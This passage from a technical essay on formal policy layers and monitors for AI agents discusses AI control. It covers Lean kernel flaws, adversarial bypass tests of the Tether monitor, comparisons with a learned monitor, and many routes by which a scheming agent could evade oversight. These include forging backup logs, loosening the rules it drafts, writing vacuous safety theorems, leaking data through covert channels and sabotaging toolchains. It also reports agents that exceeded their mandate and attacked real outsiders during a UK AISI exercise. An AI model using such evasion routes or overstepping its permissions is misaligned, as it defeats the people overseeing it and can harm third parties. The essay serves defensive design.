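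Other flaws affected the kernel, the small program that checks proofs. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), published six days apart in July, each report a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. An engineer found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another checking bug and shows a screenshot of Lean accepting a very short "proof" of the theorem.

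A runtime flaw could affect the policy layer while it runs. A kernel flaw mainly undermines trust in proofs from a dishonest author, since someone honestly proving a policy safe is unlikely to trigger it by accident. This matters for AI control because a language model may have written the proof. A second, independent proof checker reduces the risk. The one mentioned in the *Lean 4.32.2* notes did not share the kernel's flaw, although it had recently needed a fix of its own.

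### Finding and removing causes

Each of these flaws had a specific cause in the code, and Lean's developers released a fix. The runtime fix also added checks to similar operations, so that future errors of the same type would stop the program instead of corrupting its memory.

Sistla and colleagues report similar progress from adversarial testing of Tether. They instructed an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Five tasks involved stealing a protected file, and five involved making a forbidden change to a protected location. The agent had up to 15 rounds per task, and only types of action that Tether can model counted. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the developers fixed the gaps it exposed. Sistla and colleagues argue that every bypass of a formal monitor has a "concrete root cause", whereas a learned monitor may fail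 again on similar inputs after someone adjusts its prompt.

Learned checks can improve too, but their remaining errors are harder to trace. In tests reported in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 that had not been given the written policy broke it in over 98% of the episodes designed to tempt it. With the policy in its prompt, the agent still broke it in about 15% of familiar episodes and 13% of unfamiliar ones. A separate model trained to guard the policy reduced both figures to about 8%. That is a large improvement, but nobody can trace the remaining violations to a line of code, and further training might introduce new errors while removing old ones.

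The weak point in the premise is the difference between a cause that people can find and one that they have found. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared four fixed monitors of increasing strictness. They tested each against 33 variants of harmful actions:

| Monitor | Variants it allowed |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
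| Simple checks on arguments | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions for the specific task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 of 33 |

All four are deterministic, and the simple and hardened checks are two implementations of the same kind of rule. In tests with real models as agents, attackers didn't vary the form of their actions, and the two implementations performed almost identically. The simple checks let through 10% of attacks on one model and 21% on another, while the hardened checks let through 9% and 22%. An operator who ran only those tests would have had no reason to replace the simple checks.

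For the same reason, Tether's 0% shows only that one attacker ran out of successful attacks on ten tasks, and gaps may remain. Anderson made the same point about tiger teams in 1972. The premise does mean that a corrected gap stays closed unless someone changes the code.

### Tether and Auto Mode on the same runs

Sistla and colleagues also compared Tether directly with a learned monitor. They replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering in live production environments). The agent had only its main task in the harmless runs, and was also given a harmful side task in the harmful ones.

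The learned monitor was Auto Mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5. It is a relevant comparison because it is widely used. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). According to Anthropic, Auto Mode also uses fixed rules, which allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, without running the classifier. Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode with its default rules, and again with Tether's policy and each task's lists of permitted files and sites added in natural language.

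Recall is the share of harmful runs that a monitor blocked, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it blocked.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
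| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode, with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto Mode, with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

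Adding the policy in words made Auto Mode block far fewer harmless runs, because by default it often blocked edits that the task description allowed. But Auto Mode also missed more attacks overall, because it sometimes allowed requests to sites that weren't on the permitted list.

The results differ greatly between the benchmarks. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and had a third as many false positives as Tether. Its other 35 misses were on MonitoringBenchHonest, which accounts for most of Tether's overall advantage.

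The false positives also show the drawback of fixed rules that ignore intent. Of Tether's 74, 50 were edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested, and 7 were contacts with outside sites that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials justified. The other 17 came from commands such as whole-disk text searches, which Tether counts as reading the secret files. A person or a good learned monitor could recognize that such a search wasn't an attempt to steal secrets. A learned monitor's flexibility helps here, but it also let Auto Mode make exceptions to an explicit list of sites.

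Tether's perfect recall covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can trace and model. The other runs included attacks through background processes or databases, and semantic harms such as malicious code written into a permitted file. The developers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces and correcting rules that blocked too much, so neither of Tether's rates comes from new data. They based each task's permissions on its main task, without using information about the harmful side task, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't replace a test on new tasks.

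Because the runs were recordings, the agent couldn't try another route after a denial, and an honest agent couldn't recover from one. The harmful agents were also following an assigned side task and hadn't planned their actions with Tether in mind. The live adversarial test partly addresses these limitations, but it covers only ten tasks and uses an agent that had also been told to attack. The comparison is good evidence that fixed rules can stop many harmful actions at a tolerable rate of false alarms, but weaker evidence about an agent with its own aims that has had time to study the policy.

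### What changes when the model changes

If the four premises are right, the set of harmful actions that a fixed monitor allows should depend on its rules and not on the agent's model. Aljumaily and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agents worked on 13 tasks with 12 tools and encountered prompt injections, in 156 attack runs for each model and defense. The strictest monitor gave the agent only the permissions its task required.

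| Defense | Attacker's action proposed, smaller model | Attack succeeded, smaller model | Attacker's action proposed, larger model | Attack succeeded, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Marking of untrusted text, plus a learned detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Strictest fixed monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

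The fixed monitor let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. All 14 came from one task, in which the agent put a false statement about pressure into a status report it was allowed to write. The same kind of attack therefore passed on both models, at a rate that depended on how often each model obeyed the injected instruction. The effect of the warning in the prompt varied much more between the models, from almost nothing on the smaller one to a large reduction on the larger one.

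On the larger model, the learned detector outperformed the fixed monitor, stopping every attack while the monitor let 12 through, but none of the attackers had adapted to the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a fully compromised model that tried every attack available. The strictest monitor let at least one attack through in 23% of runs, but never a severe one, while the defenses based on prompts and detectors failed in every run. That last result assumes that such defenses weaken under repeated attempts, and the real runs with the larger model and the detector contradict this assumption.

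The scoring also favored the fixed monitor, because its permissions were the same as the list used to decide which actions counted as attacks. This partly explains its near-perfect record on the other twelve tasks. We learn more from which harm remained and from the fact that it was the same for both models.

An operator can rely on that result more safely than on the 1.3% or 7.7% rates, which measure how often an outsider's text misled a particular model. A scheming agent could write the false report without being misled, whenever that served its aims.

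## What still holds when the agent itself is the adversary

Most of these defenses were designed to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider misleads an honest model. In AI control, the model itself may be the source of the harm. Only some of the defenses' guarantees still hold in that case, depending on what they assume about the model.

### Two threat models

A threat model defines what an attacker can do and which parts of a system the attacker can't reach. Hempel and colleagues' threat model for prompt injection is typical. The attacker knows KAIROS's design and the operator's policy, and may control every web page, file or message that the operator hasn't declared trusted, but "not the agent or its model directly". *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in this position as "honest but vulnerable". It doesn't intend to act against the user, but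 it may mistake planted text for an instruction.

Some defenses depend entirely on the assumption that outside text prompts an agent's harmful tool calls. Gao and colleagues trained a detector that uses a model's attention weights, which govern how much each part of the input contributes to the output, to find the passage that prompted a tool call. The detector flags the call if that passage came from a source without enough authority. It has nothing to flag if no outside passage prompted the call, which could be true of every harmful call a scheming agent makes.

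Research on agent security has mostly studied attacks by outsiders. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers published up to April 2026 by how each threat unfolds over time. One class covers threats that are in the model's weights or have no separate payload, as with a misaligned model. No benchmark in the survey tested for that class. The two benchmarks that Sistla and colleagues used come closer because their harmful agents pursue a side task that no outsider planted in a document.

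A scheming agent is like an employee who has turned against the company but still has keys and knows the rules. Screening incoming mail does little to stop such a person, so companies limit what each employee can do alone, whatever the motive, and require a second person for dangerous steps. Agenra similarly requires permission for every effect from two separate lists, one for the user and one for the application. If the user's list permits two messages and the application's permits one, the agent can send only one.

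Copies of one model can do the maintenance, draft both permission lists and review the policy code. Dividing the work among these copies may provide much less protection than dividing it among three people.

### Guarantees that assume an honest planner

CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that writes the program for a task. That doesn't stop a scheming planner, which can write a harmful step after reading only the user's request. That leaves the check at each tool call, which Nikolaou and colleagues note can block some unsafe actions even if the plan is corrupt.

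How much that check achieves depends on the rule. A rule that sends a private file only to its permitted readers doesn't rely on the planner, because CaMeL's tags come from the tool that supplied the file. A rule that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source is weaker, because CaMeLoT, the extension that checks plans in advance, trusts anything the planner writes directly into the program. An address chosen by a scheming planner would therefore satisfy the rule. CaMeL's tags also miss some data flows, and these would matter more if the adversary wrote the program.

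Rules about the order of actions hold up better because CaMeLoT's model checker examines every path through the program. A rule that requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer therefore applies to any plan, whoever wrote it. However, when a plan fails, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the offending path to repair. A scheming planner could use these descriptions to look for a harmful plan that breaks no rule. The proof for LLMbda, the agent language from Garby and colleagues, also covers programs that a model writes, so it doesn't require an honest author.

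Dongol's theorem about withdrawing tools still holds, but it gives little protection against a scheming planner because it limits only the harm that planted text can add to a plan, not the harm in the plan itself. The theorem compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but ignores planted instructions. Suppose a scheming planner gives Alice a plan that sends her account number to a website. The reference agent would send the number too, so the real agent meets the theorem's standard.

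### Guarantees that cover any agent

FORGE, Tether and Agenra don't assume the agent is honest. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, so they don't have to model why it tries to send an email. Sistla and colleagues allow for an adversary who controls the agent's actions directly. Shivakumar and colleagues aim to block forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them".

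| Defense | Assumption about the model | What remains if the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' detector | Honest, but open to planted text | Nothing against actions that the model originates |
| CaMeL | The planner serves the user | Checks at each tool call, except where they trust the planner's own values |
| Dongol's theorem | The plan is acceptable | A limit on what planted text can add to the plan |
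| FORGE | None | The whole policy, if every relevant action passes the check and the facts are true |
| Tether | None | The whole policy, if Tether correctly infers what each command does |
| Agenra | None | The whole policy, if tools do only what their declarations list |

Even in the last three rows, a policy written for prompt injection may contain rules that do nothing about scheming. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce two policies on AgentDojo, and also regularly reminded the agents of the user's request. The first policy, taken from FIDES, forbids consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted text, and forbids sending confidential data to unauthorized destinations. The second checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target is acceptable. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs with reminders alone, 0.6% under the first policy and 0.9%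 under the second.

The two policies stopped outsiders almost equally well, but they would differ against a scheming agent. The first policy bans consequential calls only after the agent has read something untrusted, so an agent that had read nothing untrusted would face only the rule on confidential data. The second policy's test applies whatever the agent has read.

Attack success rates measured with outside attackers don't carry over to a scheming agent. Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of a fully compromised model is more relevant. The harm that got past their strictest monitor scored 0.69 on a ten-point scale, though that figure depends on the assumed model and the simulation's 12 tools.

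### When the agent looks for another route

Complete mediation is harder to achieve against a scheming agent, because it has a reason to search for unmonitored routes that an honest agent might use only by accident.

FORGE intercepts the functions that several agent frameworks use to call tools, along with two common Python libraries for web requests. Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee about anything that bypasses those functions and libraries. Intercepting these calls may be enough for a customer-service agent with a fixed set of tools. But the maintenance agent can write and run its own programs, so its operators would also need a sandbox that blocks every way of bypassing FORGE.

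A scheming agent could also mislead its user in its final written answer, without calling any tool. FORGE did not check that answer when it was tested under the second AgentDojo policy. The attack success rate in that test fell from 0.9% to 0.2% when Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attacks whose tool calls FORGE had fully blocked, and the remaining successes involved the final answer.

Tether observes programs at the operating-system level, so the language they are written in doesn't matter. It can block operations whose effects it can't follow, such as some ways of moving data that bypass ordinary reads and writes. Its tracing stops when the main command ends, so a policy can also forbid background processes that would keep running after that. This protects the guarantee but prevents legitimate work that needs those processes.

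Operators must also decide what happens when the analysis takes too long. Sistla and colleagues counted a run as allowed in their experiments if the analysis timed out. This didn't affect the recall figures, because only one harmful run timed out and Tether had already blocked it. In live use, an agent has some control over how long its commands take, so operators should treat a timeout as a denial.

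### Facts the agent cannot falsify

Faithful observation is the other condition that Palumbo and colleagues place on FORGE's guarantee. Datalog treats any fact that it can't find or derive as false, so a missing record can lead to opposite errors in different rules:

```
Deny(a) :- Upload(a), HasSecret(a).
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The first rule denies an upload that carries a secret. If FORGE fails to record that the agent read the inventory, the rule doesn't apply and the agent can upload the inventory. The second rule denies a protected call that has no approval. If FORGE fails to record an approval, it blocks a legitimate call, and somebody will probably complain. Requiring evidence that an action is acceptable is therefore safer against a scheming agent than looking for evidence that the action is dangerous.

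FORGE partly protects against missing and false facts. Before each verdict, the monitor waits until its records include every registered event that could have influenced the action. It also checks the user's credentials itself, so a compromised agent program can't simply claim to be acting for someone else. But if one monitored function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may reach a verdict before it has recorded them all.

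Agenra depends on each tool's declaration of its effects. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool but declared fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. If someone compromises the directory that supplies Alice's address, Agenra will apply its rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person.

An agent may also be able to create the evidence that a rule requires. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a group of agents that look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each agent must register for approval before a lookup. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized lookups in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked 40 attempts and sent back instructions to register and try again. This works well for honest agents that skip a step, but a scheming agent could register too, so the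 rule would restrain it only if the supervisor sometimes refused approval.

The same problem could affect the maintenance agent. Suppose a rule allows edits to the billing program only after a successful backup. If the policy layer checks for backups in a log that the agent can edit, the agent can record a backup that never happened. The layer should query the backup system instead.

### Rules the agent cannot change

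The guarantees also require that the agent cannot change the rules. Palumbo and colleagues exclude any policy that permits actions that could compromise the trusted base, such as editing the policy itself. In Agenra, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals.

An agent can sometimes affect enforcement without editing a rule. In one case from Dongol's follow-up paper, a planted instruction makes a coding agent change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise deny. A scheming agent could make the same change without the planted instruction. Operators therefore have to protect every setting that can alter a verdict, as well as the rules file.

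The maintenance agent's ordinary duties include installing updates and restarting services. If the policy layer runs on the same server, this work may also change the layer's trusted base. Tether can deny changes to protected system files, but the operators would need exceptions for updates, and each exception could expose part of the layer. It is simpler to run the layer on a machine that the agent doesn't maintain.

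### What Tether and Agenra ask people to trust

Both systems have a core with machine-checked proofs, and both papers list what those proofs leave to trust:

| System | Trusted part | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | Operating system kernel | Keep commands inside the isolated copy |
| | Tracing software | Report what each program did |
| | Temporary file layer and network proxy | Hold back changes and requests until the verdict |
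| | Inference code | Translate the trace into the right abstract actions |
| | Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Check the proofs and run the policy correctly |
| Agenra | Policy translation, in Python | Give the verified core the policy that the application's developers wrote |
| | Code that passes calls and values between Python and Lean | Deliver the right values |
| | Code that calls the tools | Make exactly the call that the core approved |
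| | Tools and their declarations | Have no undeclared effects |
| | Source labels, scanners and Sanitize | Classify data correctly and remove what is secret |
| | Human or automated reviewers | Approve only what they should |
| | Lean's compiler and runtime | Run the verified core correctly |

The verified part is a small fraction of the code that has to be trusted. Tether runs on Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and is far larger than the operating system that Anderson considered too big to verify in 1972. As is usual in sandbox research, Sistla and colleagues exclude kernel attacks and sandbox escapes from their threat model. This exclusion is easier to justify when the attacker is an outsider who has to act through planted text than when it is a highly capable model issuing the commands itself.

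Errors are likely in the code that traces and interprets commands. It has no proof of correctness, and the bugs its developers report finding through adversarial testing were there. Agenra relies less on the operating system and more on people describing the tools and data correctly. A scheming agent needs only one weak part, so a stronger proof about the core does little if the code around it is easier to break.

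### When a model writes the rules

The trusted base also includes whatever determines the content of the rules, which a language model often drafts. A scheming model might therefore help write the layer meant to restrain it.

Writing a security policy by hand is slow. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years. For Tether, they had a language model propose and revise the policy in a loop. They ran the policy on recorded tasks to find rules that needed improvement, and checked in Lean that the required invariants still held. The loop stopped when the invariants held and the policy no longer blocked too many harmless runs. A scheming model could exploit this process by loosening a rule that no invariant covers, if no recorded task reveals the problem.

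Palumbo and colleagues describe two checks for rules that a model has translated from a written policy:

- **Coverage** starts from the written policy and asks whether at least one rule represents each requirement.
- **Faithfulness** starts from the rules and asks whether the written policy justifies each one.

Suppose the company's policy forbids sending inventory data to outside sites. If the model leaves out a rule for this, the coverage check should catch the omission. If the model adds a rule that permits uploads to some other site, the faithfulness check should flag it because nothing in the policy supports it. A subtler error is a rule that forbids the upload only during working hours. It might pass a quick coverage check because it addresses the requirement, but the policy doesn't justify the extra condition. When a check fails, the written policy may be ambiguous, and somebody has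 to settle what it means.

These checks are not proofs, and a model from the same family as the author may share its aims or blind spots. A rule can be well formed and still be wrong. In CaMeLoT, a model can turn a user's request into requirements for the plan by choosing from ten fixed forms. Ordinary code then converts these into logical formulas. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 182 formulas produced this way were valid, but on 12 of 97 tasks the required actions didn't exactly match those in the known solution. When models wrote the formulas directly, every formula was valid on only 12 tasks for GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 96 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

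Shivakumar and colleagues measured what small errors in a policy can do by making 67 systematic changes and analyzing the results:

| Result of the change | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Legitimate work lost | 22 |
| Forbidden action allowed | 5 |
| Both | 2 |
| No change in the analysis results | 31 |
| Policy rejected as malformed | 7 |

Mistakes that blocked legitimate work were more common, and users are likely to report them. Seven changes let a forbidden action through, and errors of this kind might go unnoticed. A scheming author would deliberately introduce the errors that an honest author makes only occasionally.

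### Why an untrusted model can supply the proof

A scheming model can write a proof about the policy without anyone having to trust the model. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take great skill. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. An invalid proof therefore fails unless the kernel has a flaw of the kind its developers fixed in July 2026.

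Agenra applies the same principle to policy revisions. Python code proposes a match between the old and new counters, and Lean independently computes which permissions cover which calls before checking the match. The Python code needn't be trustworthy, because a bad match fails the check, and the worst outcome is that a harmless revision goes uncertified.

No such check exists for whether a theorem expresses what the owner wants. In Tether, a theorem about safety has this form:

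For every sequence of actions *a*: not Bad(Run(*policy*, *start*, *a*))

Run gives the state that results when the agent starts from *start* and attempts the actions in *a* under the policy. Bad describes the states that must never occur. If a model wrote the theorem as well as the proof, it could define Bad as something that can't happen under any policy, or limit the theorem to starting states that don't exist. In either case, Lean would correctly accept the proof because the theorem would be true, even though the theorem wouldn't protect anything.

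Honest mistakes are probably more common. Tether's "no secret access" invariant covers only data labeled Secret, but an owner might think it also stops the agent from reading the inventory, which is labeled Sensitive. A different invariant limits where Sensitive data may go. Another protects system files except those on a list of exemptions, so a reviewer has to read that list too.

A person therefore has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the labels that the files start with, but not the proof, which may be long. Reading these is much less work than checking the whole policy by hand. The core of "no secret access" takes two lines, while the policy has 24 rules and many exemptions.

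### The tools underneath

Even careful reading of the policy code can't rule out sabotage by the tools that turn it into a running program. Ken Thompson argued in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He described a compiler that secretly adds a way past the password check when it compiles the login program. The compiler also adds the sabotaging code to any new version of itself that it compiles, so the source code of both programs can be clean.

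He added that the sabotage could be in any program that handles other programs, or even in a processor's microcode, and that it is harder to detect at lower levels. Tether and Agenra both depend on tools of this kind, including Lean's compiler. No team could write all of them from scratch, so every team has to ask who wrote each one and who could have altered it. If a model contributes to the compiler, the kernel or the build system, it has chances to interfere well beyond the policy layer.

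One precaution is to build the layer with tools from before the model existed, since the model can't have altered those copies. But older tools contain known flaws. A version of Lean from before July 2026, for example, would lack that month's fixes to the kernel that checks proofs. An operator who wants both protections has to apply the later fixes to the older version and have people review each one.

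## What a policy layer cannot catch

A policy layer will allow some harm even if nobody has tampered with it, every action passes through it, and the facts it receives are true. Its rules can test only for conditions that someone has written down and that the layer can observe. The layer can miss harm that comes from the content of a permitted file, a permission broader than anyone intended, an inference from harmless-looking behavior, work the agent never does, or steps spread over several sessions or agents.

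### Harm in the content of a permitted action

Semantic harm lies in the meaning of an action that the rules allow. The maintenance agent may edit the company's billing program, so it could write either of these lines to compute an invoice total:

```
total = round(subtotal + tax, 2)
total = ceil((subtotal + tax) * 100) / 100
```

Suppose an agent maintains a program that calculates what customers pay. It could write a line that uses "round", which gives the nearest cent, or "ceil", which always rounds up, so that customers as a group pay slightly too much. In Tether, the policy engine from Sistla and colleagues, both edits appear as the same action, a write to the same file with the same labels. A rule written in those terms has to allow both or deny both, and denying both would stop the agent from maintaining the program. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the harm that got past the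 strictest monitor also depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. It was a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks of recorded agent runs, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They estimate that no formal monitor can handle 28.2% of runs on the first and 22.1% on the second, because a language model needs to inspect the content. A stricter policy that forbids background processes and database access could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. It would block these runs or ask the user, regardless of what the background process or database query does.

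It isn't clear which runs these percentages are based on. Tether's main test covered only runs in which it could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues begin their discussion of these limits with the replayable runs left out of that test, so the percentages are probably based on those. But the sentence that gives the percentages refers to the benchmarks' runs in general, and the paper gives no counts.

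How much Tether's 100% recall in the main test shows depends on which runs the percentages describe. If they describe only the leftover runs, semantic cases make up a smaller share of each benchmark than those percentages. If they describe all the runs that could be replayed, the two groups together account for 64.5% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 93.6% of LinuxArena, and the main test would have covered at most 35.5% of the first and 6.4% of the second. Under either reading, the estimates don't give the share of attacks that would get past Tether, because they don't separate harmful runs from harmless ones.

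Fixed code can check for some semantic harm if the owner specifies what correct content looks like. The company could require every invoice total to equal the sum of its parts, rounded to the nearest cent. Fixed code could then run the edited program on several thousand stored invoices and reject the edit if any total was wrong, which would catch the upward rounding. This test is reliable only if the agent can't change the stored invoices or the expected totals, and it would still miss a fault that affects only other invoices. A proof about the program could cover every possible invoice, but only for the properties someone stated, and nobody will list everything a billing program shouldn't do.

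The layer can at least delay the harm in the remaining cases. An edit to the billing program does not affect customers until the company starts using the new version, so a rule can hold the edit in a staged copy until a person or a learned monitor has read it.

### Permission wider than authority

An agent's permission is what the layer allows it to do, while its authority here means what the operator intended it to do. The maintenance agent has permission to upload to the reporting site, and its operator intended it to upload status reports. If the site also lets account holders publish pages or replace old reports through uploads, the rule allows the agent to do those things too.

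An incident in July 2026 showed how wide this gap can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

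No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A policy layer that correctly enforced a policy of open internet access would have had no basis for denying any of the 19 actions.

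Given the purpose of the access, a narrower rule could allow downloads from a list of sites that host the necessary tools and deny every request that posts, uploads or registers anything. This would probably have prevented the actions against outsiders, because the agents could affect those people only by sending something. A list of permitted sites alone would have been much weaker, because public code-hosting sites let visitors contact developers as well as download their software.

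AISI could have gone further by copying the tools to its own server in advance and cutting the connection. But either restriction would have made the exercise less realistic, and AISI wanted to measure what a model could do with a human attacker's resources.

A narrower rule would also have worked regardless of what the agents believed about the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. An instruction to stay within the exercise would therefore have relied on a judgment that these models often made badly or didn't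 act on.

The incident isn't clear evidence of scheming, because the agents were pursuing their assigned task and AISI can't say exactly when they understood that their actions were real. The case for a narrower rule doesn't depend on whether they were scheming. AISI (2026) later wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

The best general remedy for excess permission is to start with only the permissions the task needs and require someone to justify each addition. AISI now treats internet access this way. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October it had tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was resuming most of the work.

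Someone still has to foresee what an agent might do with each permission, and that changes as models improve. AISI accepted the risk of open access with earlier, less capable models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision soon enough. Operators can guard against this by giving permissions an expiry date, so somebody has to renew them for each new model. They can also compare the log of allowed actions with the list of permissions and remove those the agent's work has never required.

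### Information that flows without being copied

An agent can sometimes learn protected information without reading it. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, an agent is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's. If it sees an event marked "weekly", it can infer that the event is probably on next week's calendar too, even though the access rule worked as written.

In 1973, Butler Lampson described a broader version of this difficulty as the confinement problem, which is how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. He pointed out that a program might signal through something nobody intended for communication, such as the load it puts on a shared computer. Confinement in Hempel and colleagues' sense is a weaker condition, requiring only that effects leave the environment through the monitor.

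Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave computer security a precise standard in 1982, called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe. For a program that always gives the same output for the same inputs, let *s* be the secret input, *p* the public input and *P(s, p)* the public output. Noninterference then requires:

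*P(s₁, p) = P(s₂, p)* for all *s₁*, *s₂* and *p*

In other words, changing the secret never changes the public output. This condition compares two runs, so examining one run can't show whether it holds. Suppose two disk-check programs both read the inventory. The first always prints "passed", and the second prints "passed" only if the inventory lists a certain server. When the inventory lists that server, both programs read the same file and print the same word. A monitor that sees only these events has to give both runs the same verdict, although only the second program reveals anything about the inventory.

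A monitor can even create a leak by stopping runs. Schneider observes that a set of runs may satisfy an information-flow policy while a smaller set taken from it violates the policy. For example, take a program that holds one secret bit and prints a random bit, and a monitor that stops every run in which the two differ:

| Secret bit | Printed bit | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
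| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Stopped |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Stopped |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

Adding the monitor lets anyone who sees a printed bit learn the secret, even though the bit reveals nothing without the monitor. Stopping more runs can never violate a safety property, so noninterference is not a safety property. By Schneider's theorem, no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly noninterference.

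A program can branch on a secret, using it to decide what to do next, without copying any of it. Labels that follow only the steps the program takes can miss what can be inferred about the secret from the steps it skips. Researchers had described this general problem by the 1970s, and Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL's tags.

The timing of an agent's otherwise harmless messages, or how long it takes to answer, may leak a secret. A layer can reduce this leakage by releasing messages at fixed times, but this slows the agent's work.

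A denial can reveal information. If a request for a forbidden file gets a different reply from a request for a file that doesn't exist, the agent learns that the forbidden file exists. Ordinary labels don't record this, because the layer returned no protected data. Tether's context label doesn't record it either, because a denied action leaves Tether's security state unchanged.

In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) proposes recording each denial and treating the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. Fixed rules can then block that call if it would send data outside the system. In three test scenarios, one of which involved a denial, the system blocked every attack, while a simpler check based on labels missed them all. Chinaei built the scenarios to represent the problem, so they show that the mechanism works but not how it would perform in general use. This approach will also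 flag some harmless calls, because nobody can see which later actions a denial influenced. Chinaei doesn't claim full noninterference.

A simpler precaution is to give the agent the same reply whether a file is forbidden or missing. But explaining denials helped honest agents find permitted alternatives in the customer-service tests, so vaguer replies could lower their success rate. Operators could send the full explanation to a log that the agent can't read and give the agent a short version.

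#### What a proof about the language adds

A proof about a programming language can establish noninterference because it covers every possible run of a program. One example is the soundness theorem for LLMbda, the agent language from Garby and colleagues. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so the theorem compares probabilities. Roughly, changing the secret inputs doesn't change how likely each public result is, leaving aside differences in whether the program finishes. The theorem holds because each evaluation step passes on the labels of the data it uses.

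The proofs also cover the interpreter that calls the model, which matters because tracking often fails at the boundary with ordinary code. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, runs inside an untracked loop that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. Most guarantees allow a leak of that size, but unlimited retries could reveal the whole secret.

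LLMbda also lets a program explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted, for instance after checking it. A separate theorem shows that doing so doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. Reviewers can find these exceptions in the program's text, but they can't find gaps in the tracking that way.

The theorem doesn't cover whether a program finishes, so it can't guarantee anything about how long the program takes, and timing could still leak information. Operators also have to limit how often a program can run on the same secret. The theorem applies only to programs written in LLMbda, so it doesn't cover the shell commands and other software that the maintenance agent runs.

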